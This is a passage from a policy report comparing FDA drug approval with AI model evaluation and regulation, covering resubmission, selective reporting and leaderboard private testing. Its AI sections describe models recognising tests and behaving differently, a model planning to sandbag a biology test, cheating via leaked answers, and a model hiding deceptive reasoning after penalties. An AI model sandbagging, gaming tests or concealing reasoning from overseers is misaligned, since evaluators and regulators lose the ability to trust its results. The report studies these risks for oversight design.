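Sacks and his co-authors worked at the FDA and had access to its internal reviews and correspondence. They studied all 302 drugs with a new active ingredient that companies first submitted between October 2000 and September 2012, leaving out biological products, diagnostic products and seven applications that companies withdrew before a decision. They followed the applications until June 2013.

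The FDA approved 151 of the 302 drugs in the first round. Companies resubmitted applications for 87 of the other 151, and the agency approved 55 of these in the second round, 13 in the third and three in later rounds. This brought the total to 222 of the 302 drugs, or 73.5%. The total would probably rise with longer follow-up, because companies whose applications the FDA refused in 2012 had had little time to respond.

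Half of applications succeeded in the first round, and 63% of resubmissions succeeded in the second. In the running example, an unchanged product's chance of passing falls from 55% to 28% after a failure, so something other than repeated review of unchanged drugs must explain the higher success rate of resubmissions.

Companies with hopeless drugs may have given up. About 58% of refused applications came back. If that share of refused developers returned in the running example, including every one with a safe product, only about 34% would pass the second time. Giving up could therefore explain part of the rise in that example, but not a rate above 60%. The example's pass rates are invented, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that repairs mattered too. A more lenient FDA in the second round would also fit the figures.

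The reasons for refusal support the idea that repairs mattered. Sacks and colleagues counted the drugs with deficiencies in efficacy, safety, or both. The remaining drugs had only manufacturing or labelling problems, and subtracting the other drugs' figures from the totals gives their outcome.

| Problem at the first refusal | Drugs refused | Later approved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing or labelling only | 23 | 19 | 83% |
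| Safety only | 39 | 24 | 62% |
| Efficacy only | 48 | 15 | 31% |
| Safety and efficacy | 41 | 13 | 32% |

The reason for a refusal would matter much less if persistence alone won approvals. A company can correct a factory process or a label, and can sometimes manage a safety problem with warnings and restrictions on use, but it can't make an ineffective drug work. In 11 cases, more patients had died on the new drug than on the comparison treatment, and none of those drugs won approval during the study. However, the table shows only an association, and companies may also have abandoned drugs with weak efficacy sooner than those with a faulty label.

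Many refusals were about the quality of the evidence. The FDA couldn't determine a suitable dose for 24 of the refused drugs. For 20, it objected to what the trials had measured, such as tumour growth instead of survival. For another 20, different measures of benefit gave conflicting results. A new trial can solve these problems without any change to the drug. In the models, a failed test is evidence against the product, but these refusals often meant that the regulator couldn't yet tell whether the drug should be approved.

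Applications can also fail many times. *An Evaluation of US Food and Drug Administration's Program* covers 260 applications to register HIV drugs, many of them generics, for use in poorer countries. The FDA refused 95 of the applications at least once, 42 at least twice, 20 at least three times and one six times. After each of the first three refusals, between 40% and 48% of the refused applications were refused again. Manufacturing and chemistry problems made up 44% of the reasons for refusal, and problems with labels and factory inspections made up most of the rest. An error budget that made each round harder would have mainly penalised repairable faults and would have delayed HIV treatment.

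### The newest success rates

First-round approval rates appear to have risen. In Sacks and colleagues' sample, the FDA approved 68% of priority applications in the first round and 40% of standard ones. (Priority review is for drugs that treat serious conditions and seem to offer a significant improvement.) The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* gives preliminary figures of 76% for priority applications and 68% for standard ones filed in the 2024 fiscal year. Some of the difference may arise because the newer figures cover a wider range of applications, including biological products.

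RAPS's *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025* quotes an FDA official as saying that 85% of the new drugs approved in 2025 passed in the first round. This is a share of approvals rather than of all applications, so it excludes drugs that are still waiting or have failed for good. The comparable figure for Sacks and colleagues' sample is 151 of 222, or 68%.

The rise from 68% to 85% could mean that companies now prepare better applications, that fewer weak applicants apply, or that the FDA has become more lenient. These are very different cases in the models, and the success rate alone isn't enough to tell which explains the rise.

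### Refusals before the review

The FDA refused to file 98 (4%) of the 2,475 applications that Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) studied in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*. The applications dated from 2008 to 2017, and about half were for new uses of approved drugs. Companies later resubmitted 53 of the 98, after a median of six months, and 38 of those had won approval by July 2019.

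A company that disagrees with a refusal can insist on a full review of the application as it stands. Four did so, and none won approval. In the models' terms, they incurred the penalty for another failed round without improving the product or the application. Four cases are too few to estimate an approval rate, and the companies that insisted may already have had weaker applications.

In 27 of the 103 letters, the FDA pointed out that the company had ignored its earlier free advice, most often about trial design. Advice before the first round may prevent fewer failed rounds than one would hope, although the study does not show how many companies followed the FDA's advice and avoided a refusal.

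### What companies told the public

Companies can't easily mislead the FDA about a refusal, because the FDA wrote the letter, but until recently they could choose to tell everyone else very little about it. *Comparison of Content of FDA Letters Not Approving Applications for New Drugs* (Lurie, Chahal and colleagues, 2015) compared refusal letters with companies' press releases. The sample was 61 complete response letters that the FDA sent between August 2008 and June 2013 (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2015).

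Companies issued no press release for 11 of the 61 letters. Press releases covered only 93 of the FDA's 687 statements, or 14%. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *FDA Publishes 200 Complete Response Letters* (2025), companies left out 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and efficacy, and when the agency wanted a new trial, they failed to mention it about 40% of the time. Seven letters reported more deaths among treated patients, but only one press release mentioned this.

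Companies were even more secretive about refusals to file. They disclosed 16 of the 103 letters that Chahal and colleagues studied, and 35 of the 644 reasons in them. Companies with shares traded in the United States disclosed 14 of their 42 letters, while private companies disclosed one of 35.

These figures fit the theory of disclosure by managers who may or may not have news. Companies announce about 88% of their new drug applications, so investors often know that a decision is coming. About half of the applications in Sacks and colleagues' sample failed in the first round, so silence after a full review looks suspicious. Companies announced 50 of the 61 refusals. The FDA refuses to file only 4% of applications, so silence at that stage gives investors little reason to suspect a refusal. It therefore protects the company better, and most companies stayed silent. This reading is an inference,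 since the two samples contain different companies and a refusal after a full review is also bigger news.

The press releases are harder to reconcile with the full-disclosure argument, because companies admitted the refusal but withheld most of the reasons. Investors couldn't tell how many reasons there were, which may be enough to explain why companies withheld them.

### The FDA publishes the letters

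In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters from 2020 to 2024. Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?* that the agency had later approved all of the drugs concerned and that most of the letters were already public. The release therefore changed less than the announcement suggested, and it posed little risk to companies whose drugs had since been approved.

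The FDA changed its policy with the second release, in September, when it posted 89 letters about applications that were pending or that companies had withdrawn. Wicks and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency, Act II*, describe this as the first time the public could see letters for drugs that had not since been approved. The agency also promised to publish new letters promptly. It plans to release more batches for withdrawn and abandoned applications, according to *FDA releasing Complete Response Letters for drugs and biologics*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

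The model of certifiers that publish refusals predicts that the applicants least likely to pass will now be the most reluctant to apply. It's too early to check this, and the 85% figure for 2025 doesn't help because companies had submitted almost all of those applications before September.

A company can avoid having a letter published by withdrawing its application before the FDA sends one. In the period Sacks and colleagues studied, companies did this with only seven of 309 applications. If publicity works as a penalty, early withdrawals should become more common, especially among small firms that depend on a single drug. The published letters also show later applicants what the FDA objects to, which could help them improve their drugs or only their applications.

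### Registered trials and unreported results

Doctors and patients mostly see what journals publish, while the FDA sees the trials in the application. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) measured selective reporting by searching the journals for each of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants in FDA files.

| FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published as favourable | Published as unfavourable | Not published |
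|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Unfavourable or unclear | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Journal readers would have seen favourable results in 94% of the published trials, when the true share was 51%. The regulator, which could demand the full record, got a far more accurate picture of the same companies' tests. This is good evidence that selective reporting happens when nobody can check. It doesn't show how far journal readers were misled, since some may have allowed for missing trials.

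US law now requires the sponsors of many trials to register them and to report results within a year of completion. In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials with results due between March 2018 and September 2019. Sponsors reported results on time for 41% of the trials, and for 64% by the end of the study. Companies did better than universities and hospitals. The law allows fines for late reporting, but DeVito and colleagues thought weak enforcement probably explained the poor record. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many results sponsors would have reported without the law, or how many more they would report if fines were likely.

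Favourable results became rarer once trial registration was normal. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials, funded by a US government institute, of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with two of the 25 published later.

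Preregistration should produce a fall, because researchers who have to name their main measure in advance can't choose the most flattering one afterwards. But the drop from 57% to 8% is only an association with registration, and other things changed over the same years. For example, standard treatment for heart disease improved, which makes it harder for a new drug to show an added benefit. Comparing registered and unregistered trials of similar treatments in the same years would be a stronger test, though the two groups could still differ because careful researchers might be more likely to register.

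### Predictions the drug data can't test

McClellan's model predicts that drugs approved after a failed round will be unsafe more often than drugs approved at once. Withdrawals in Sacks and colleagues' sample are too few to test this, since companies withdrew only one approved drug for safety reasons during the study, the painkiller valdecoxib in 2005. Even if every unsafe drug were known, the sample would be too small. The gap in the running example, 5% against 8%, is smaller than the chance variation one would expect between 151 quick approvals and 71 slow ones.

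The files also don't show how often the FDA is wrong to refuse a drug. A refused drug doesn't reach the market, so nobody finds out whether it would have helped patients. Without the number of false refusals, one can't say whether the approval threshold is too strict. The attempt to derive the best p-value threshold from drug costs and revenues avoids this problem by reasoning from companies' incentives. But many refusals were about doses, measures and factories, which a single p-value doesn't capture.

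The largest gap concerns fines, because the FDA doesn't fine companies for submitting evidence that fails. Some applicants are exempt from the application fee, including most of those with drugs for rare diseases. In principle, a researcher could compare exempt and paying applicants to see whether the risk of losing a quarter of the fee, $1.15 million, leads companies to submit more complete files. But drugs for rare diseases differ from other drugs in many ways, and that amount is probably too small to change a large company's decision.

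## How far AI evaluations and AI rules fit the models

The models in this report assume that the regulator can check the evidence, that the tested product is the one the developer releases, and that the developer knows roughly what will happen after a refusal. AI evaluations only partly meet the first two conditions. Whether the third holds depends on the jurisdiction, and current AI rules contain little about developers that fail and try again.

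### Whether a test score is hard evidence

Each score on an automated test applies to one configuration of a model, which the developer usually chooses. The score looks like hard evidence because an outsider can in principle put the same questions to the same model, but a different configuration can produce a different result. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It lists choices that can change a result, including the wording of the prompts, how much the model reasons before answering, whether its safeguards are on, and which company's servers run it. Answers vary somewhat between runs even when the tester sets the randomness to zero.

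Outsiders often don't know these evaluation settings. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had published a result. Where several organisations had published the same measurement, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in about half of cases. These are public benchmark results, and a regulator could demand the missing details in a submission. Without those details, an outsider can't reproduce a score and must largely trust whoever reported it.

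Dangerous-capability tests create another problem because a low score is the favourable result. They measure, for example, how much an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. In the models of hidden testing, a developer with an unsafe product has to pay for extra runs to find a favourable result, and this expense makes a selective file informative. In a dangerous-capability test, the developer can get a favourable result by making less effort, which saves money. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), points out that the same AI model can perform very differently depending on how testers prompt it and which tools they give it. Suppose that half-hearted testing raises an unsafe product's pass rate in the running example from 20% to 60%. A product that passes then has a 0.60 probability of being safe, but a regulator that assumes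 the test was thorough will put the probability at 0.82.

The developer can also choose whether to test with the safeguards on, which shows what an ordinary user would get, or off, which shows what someone who had bypassed them would get. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* finds that leading companies rarely test both versions and argues that either result alone can mislead. McCaslin and colleagues mention two tests in which an OpenAI model scored higher with its safeguards than without them, so a regulator can't assume that testing without safeguards shows the worst case.

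### Models that recognise a test

A genuine, reproducible test result can still be of little use to the regulator if the model behaves differently after release. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, compare this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. The model's behaviour only has to depend on whether a test is under way, which, as with the cars, doesn't require consciousness or desires.

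Their example is a coding assistant with a 50% chance of being misaligned, in which case it would deliberately write insecure code. It passes 1,000 tests and will then do 10,000 real jobs. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code 1% of the time in both tests and real jobs, it would almost certainly fail at least one test, so a clean record would reduce the probability of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But if the assistant can always tell a test from a real job, a misaligned one can pass every test, and the clean record leaves the probability at 50%.

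In the running example, suppose some unsafe models recognise the test and then pass 90% of the time, as safe ones do. One pass justifies approval only if no more than one in seven unsafe models recognise the test. Requiring more passes helps at first, because it removes the unsafe models that don't. But if more than one in three unsafe models recognise the test, no number of passes will raise the probability of safety to 0.75, because a model that recognises one test will recognise the next. An error budget fails in the same way, because it relies on a known chance that an unsafe product passes each round.

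IAPS's policy paper *Evaluation Awareness* says that OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic have shown that frontier models can distinguish tests from real use with high reliability. Nobody knows what share of unsafe models would exploit the difference. The international network asks evaluators to report any sign in a model's output that it has recognised a test, but warns that a model may recognise a test without showing it.

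Kovařík and colleagues reproduce one transcript with plain signs of a test. The test documents given to Claude 3.7 stated that a high biology score would prevent its deployment. In its written reasoning, the model first planned to give some wrong answers, then treated the situation as a possible test of ethics. It submitted the correct answers. Models can also score well by exploiting flaws in a test, such as answers left in the test files. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this cheating because the score no longer measures the intended skill.

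Repairs between rounds can be hard to judge. Kovařík and colleagues cite an OpenAI experiment in which researchers penalised a model for deceptive reasoning, and the model learned to hide signs of that reasoning but kept the original behaviour. A developer could cause the same result by accident if, after a refusal, it trained the model on the failed test until it passed, and that pass would then be little evidence of safety.

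### Private variants on a public leaderboard

The best-documented case of hidden testing in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The site turns these votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025. Many of the authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

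They found that the site let companies test several anonymous variants in private without having to publish all the scores. By their count, Meta tested 27 private variants between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10. Meta tested another 16 on the site's leaderboard for image tasks. Academic labs tested none.

Singh and colleagues measured the benefit by submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them. A company that published only the higher score would have gained several places, in the first case purely by luck.

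LMArena, the site's operator, disputes the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but their paper gives two conflicting results for it, a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants and a gain of about 50 points from 20. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these numbers depend entirely on an arbitrary assumption about how widely the variants' scores are spread. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which fades as new votes arrive. LMArena simulated identical submissions, according to its technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, so its estimate covers only the gain from luck.

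The two identical copies had margins of error of roughly 20 points either way, which suggests a somewhat larger effect. With errors of that size, the luckiest of 27 identical variants would score about 20 points too high on average. When the variants differ, part of the gain is real, and LMArena argues that helping companies find their best model is good. That argument is fair if the company then releases the variant it tested. Meta's leaderboard entry was a version of Llama 4 customised to appeal to voters, and Willison (2025) quotes LMArena as saying that Meta should have made this clearer.

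Repeated testing also gave companies data they could train on. When Singh and colleagues went from one private variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In another experiment, they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related test set rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that an AI judge scores this test set, with no human votes, so the result doesn't show how the model would do on the leaderboard. Still, a developer that sees the questions in each round could learn to pass a safety test in much the same way.

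Singh and colleagues asked the site to publish every score permanently and to cap private variants, for example at three at a time. The operator, now called Arena, has done neither. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets a company test several private variants, whose results only that company sees. But if a model was tested anonymously before release, its score now stays "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. The LMArena policy that followed the dispute required this only if a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. The April version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let the provider choose a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) when the site tested a public model. The current policy no longer mentions this.

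The new votes Arena collects after release remove the part of the score that came from luck, even though nobody outside Arena and the company knows how many variants were tested privately. A safety regulator could do the same by running its own new test on the final version, but it would have to test before release, because testing a dangerous model afterwards would be too late.

### Reporting standards and the runs left out

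Few reporting standards cover unreported runs. The STREAM standard calls for the exact model version, the safeguards in place during the test, and the number of runs behind the published figures. A developer that discarded half its runs could report only the number that remained, which would satisfy the standard's wording but not its intent. STREAM also calls for developers to disclose whether they tried other test conditions and, if so, the results, partly to discourage "cherry-picking". *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on three leading models with the standard. All three had gaps, though each included useful details that the others left out.

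The international network's guidance is stricter. It tells evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why, and to label each log as a debugging, development or final run. It also tells them to keep the final test items, typically 20% to 30% of the total, separate from the items they use to adjust prompts. A regulator with these records could see most of what selective reporting would hide. However, the network wrote the guidance for independent evaluators, and the guidance doesn't bind developers.

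Other proposals rely on reputation or registration. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contains a scoring scheme that gives research a zero on one criterion if it has obvious selective reporting and no negative results. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that government AI safety institutes run a secure register for studies of how much a model helps people do harm. Researchers would submit their plans for independent review before collecting data. Such a confidential register would let a regulator count a developer's attempts without making dangerous methods public.

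AI developers sometimes have good reasons to keep information confidential. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from a Canadian government department, recommends "selective disclosure", which means withholding details that could help attackers. It doesn't call for unreported runs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from an industry group, notes that a finding that confirms a new biological threat may be too sensitive to publish, so the disclosure of some items depends on the result.

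Outsiders can't tell what this silence means, just as they can't tell whether a silent manager has a forecast. The developer may have found something dangerous, run no test, or wanted to protect its methods. The regulator can avoid this problem by receiving everything in confidence. For the public, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that an independent body see the sensitive details and publish a statement about them.

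### What follows a refusal

No regime described here fines a developer for submitting a model that fails. The usual cost is delay.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What the developer can do after a refusal | Cost of the failed round |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | the developer | add safeguards and assess the model again | delay |
| EU AI Act certificates for some high-risk systems | an assessment body | repair the system and apply again | delay, a new assessment, and a refusal that other bodies know about |
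| US voluntary framework | federal agencies | not public | not public |
| US export controls on Anthropic, June 2026 | the Commerce Department | no published procedure | 19 days without its two best models on the market |
| Arena's private tests | users' votes | test another variant | none |

Under the voluntary Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a signatory may release a model only if it judges the model's systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again. The developer therefore judges its own model, and the Code neither limits the number of rounds nor makes later ones stricter. The Code also requires evaluations to be reproducible and valid outside the test setting, as the international network's guidance notes.

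The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models for breaking its rules, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that tests honestly, fails and holds back its model pays nothing, while one that hides the failure risks a fine. This targets selective reporting, but how well it deters depends on the chance of detection. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million. If the company expects a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the fine averages at most €30 million, which may be small compared with the value of an early release.

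The Act's certificates are closer to drug approval. Independent assessors, called notified bodies, issue them mainly for some biometric systems. Developers of most other high-risk systems on the Act's list assess themselves, and general-purpose AI models don't go through this process. A body that refuses a certificate has to give detailed reasons. If the fault lies in the training data, the developer has to retrain the system before applying again. Requiring a repair before resubmission is similar to what the models support.

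In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary process. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, it requires national security agencies to build a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and to design a framework through which developers can ask whether an unreleased model falls under the process. Companies can give the government access up to 30 days before release. Lawfare, a legal publication, reports that an earlier draft set the limit at 90 days. The order states that it doesn't authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", according to *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

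Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company could offer them again from July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, calls the overall result a licensing system in practice. In the same month as the withdrawal, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did so under government pressure and said such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default".

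Anthropic's 19-day delay is the clearest loss any AI developer has suffered under these arrangements. At the 10% discount rate used earlier, it reduces the value of an approval by only about 0.5%. The loss is larger if rivals catch up quickly. If a new model earns most of its money in its first six months, the delay takes up about a tenth of that period. But as with waiting periods, delay alone rarely stops a developer from applying.

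The Anthropic case also differs from a failed round in the models because the company had no public standard to meet. Rozenshtein, a law professor, describes the government's letter as "standardless" and based on contested technical facts. The EFF, a digital rights group, points out that other AI models with similar hacking abilities faced no export controls. If the government refuses safe and unsafe AI models equally often, no penalty can separate them.

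### Secret tests and secret rules

The administration finished its AI framework by August 1 but didn't publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House wouldn't disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. A nonprofit sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. The government then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

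There is a good argument for classifying the test questions, because developers can't train an AI model to pass a hidden test as easily as a public one. The argument doesn't extend to the approval threshold or to what happens after a refusal. A threshold can encourage developers to test for longer, as in Henry and Ottaviani's model, only if they know it in advance. Developers also can't weigh up a penalty if they don't know what leads to it. Companies in the programme may know more than the public does, which would reduce these problems for them but not for newcomers.

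Secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether politics influences decisions. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the government recently asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which is supposed to be independent, to report informally to a White House office. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the approval system opaque and "almost vibes-based".

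### Shopping among verifiers

Several proposals give private or semi-private organisations a role in testing models. If a developer can choose its verifier and keep refusals secret, it can approach one after another until it gets a certificate. If three verifiers run independent tests, a certificate from one of them gives the regulator no better evidence of safety than a pass after three hidden attempts.

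The problem gets worse if verifiers compete by being lenient. Suppose every developer first goes to a strict verifier, which uses the test from the running example. Those that fail then go to a lenient one, which passes half of all unsafe products. Out of 1,000 products, the strict verifier certifies 450 safe and 100 unsafe ones, and the lenient one adds 45 safe and 200 unsafe ones. If the two certificates look the same, a certified product has a 0.62 probability of being safe, and the regulator shouldn't accept either. If the regulator can tell them apart, it can accept the strict verifier's certificate and ignore the other. Developers that pay their own verifiers will tend to avoid strict ones, which gives verifiers a financial reason to be lenient.

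The AI Act contains two rules against trying several assessment bodies. A developer has to declare that it hasn't submitted the same application to another body, and each body has to tell the others about certificates it refuses. The second rule matters more, because it lets a new body treat the earlier failure as evidence. As with error budgets, the rule works only if the bodies recognise a slightly changed system as a resubmission.

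A regulator could go further by assigning verifiers to developers, paying the verifiers from a common fund and requiring them to report every test. These steps follow from the theoretical models, but there is no evidence yet on how they would work for AI. Arena shares the results of private tests only with the AI model's provider. Without these steps, a developer could use several such services and publish only the most flattering score.

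### Whether approval suits AI at all

Besides the difficulty of defining the product, Carpenter and Ezell give three reasons to doubt approval regulation: deep uncertainty about the harms, risks that can spread from one place to others, and the number of parties who build and use an AI system. Each of these weakens part of the models. If nobody can estimate the harm from an unsafe AI model, the regulator can't set an approval threshold by comparing the losses from approving an unsafe one and rejecting a safe one. If harm spreads, withdrawing the AI model later may not stop it, which is a reason for a stricter threshold. If one company trains an AI model and another adapts it, the regulator has to decide whose attempts to count.

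They argue that better evaluations and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could solve some of these problems with approval. The NYU Stern Center similarly argues that although the 2026 order rejects licensing, it creates a government test for dangerous capabilities, which any workable mandatory system would need.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed more extensive controls. In a June essay that Rozenshtein quotes, he argued that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if third-party assessment finds unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside AI companies, and government power to block risky training. He also proposed that companies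 wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Evaluators inside a company would address hidden testing more directly than any fine, because they could see the failed runs. Power over training would let the government intervene before a model is finished, which matters if the danger begins inside the company. The proposed wait would give evaluators more time, but it would apply to safe and unsafe models alike, so it isn't a penalty in this report's sense and wouldn't discourage weak applicants in particular. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would serve the companies it regulates. Fixed compliance costs do burden small firms more, as fines do in the models, though a law could exempt firms that don't build the most capable AI systems.

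Other critics worry more about the government's power. The James Madison Institute argues that a government that can keep AI companies from earning revenue can extract concessions from them, first for safety and later for political ends. It cites China, where the government can veto AI products, as a warning. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce this risk, but there is no public sign of either in the current American arrangements. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that a mandatory permit system would need authority from an existing law or a new one passed by Congress. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is already voluntary "in name only".

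Critics and supporters of approval could therefore agree on some reforms. Approval would be less arbitrary and penalties more accurate if the regulator published its threshold, gave a written reason for each refusal and explained how to reapply. These reforms would not settle whether current tests are good enough to base a refusal on.

### The nearest model built for AI

No model of AI regulation yet seems to combine hidden tests, resubmission and penalties. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) comes closest. It simulates a company that reports a safety or compliance figure to an auditor in each of 12 rounds, and the auditor checks only some of the figures. The company's strategies include reporting old figures, adding a fixed bias and picking the most flattering of several defensible measurements.

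The auditor flags a report if it differs from the true figure by more than sampling error would explain. With a reported figure p based on n cases and no extra tolerance, the limit is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If the company reports 40% when the truth is 35%, the auditor flags the 5-point exaggeration in a report on 1,000 cases, where the limit is 3 percentage points, but not in a report on 100 cases, where the limit is 9.6 points. A minimum sample size prevents this. An AI developer could exploit a similar rule by running fewer tests and citing the wide margin of error.

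Picking the best of five measurements also inflates the reported figure. In the simulation, the measurements vary around the truth with a standard deviation of 4 points, so the best of five is about 4.7 points too high on average. All five could come from defensible methods, so the company could do this without stating anything false.

A company that knows which rounds the auditor will check can report honestly in those and exaggerate in the others. Keeping a random schedule secret helps, but checking more often after a suspicious report doesn't, because the checked reports never look suspicious. If the auditor secretly picks four of the 12 rounds, a company that exaggerates in one round escapes a check on it two times in three, but one that exaggerates in three rounds escapes checks on all three only about a quarter of the time. As with secret test questions, the auditor can publish the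 rule for choosing rounds and keep secret only which rounds were chosen.

Burnat and Davidson's model has no approval decision, and the company loses nothing when it is detected. They chose the strategies themselves rather than calculating what a profit-seeking company would do. Some of their numbers are illustrative, and none come from real companies' records. To answer this report's question, the model would need to include the value of approval, the cost of each test and a penalty for failure, and let the developer decide when to repair, resubmit or quit. It would also need to allow for products that recognise tests, because the economic models of drug approval don't include drugs that behave differently during a trial.
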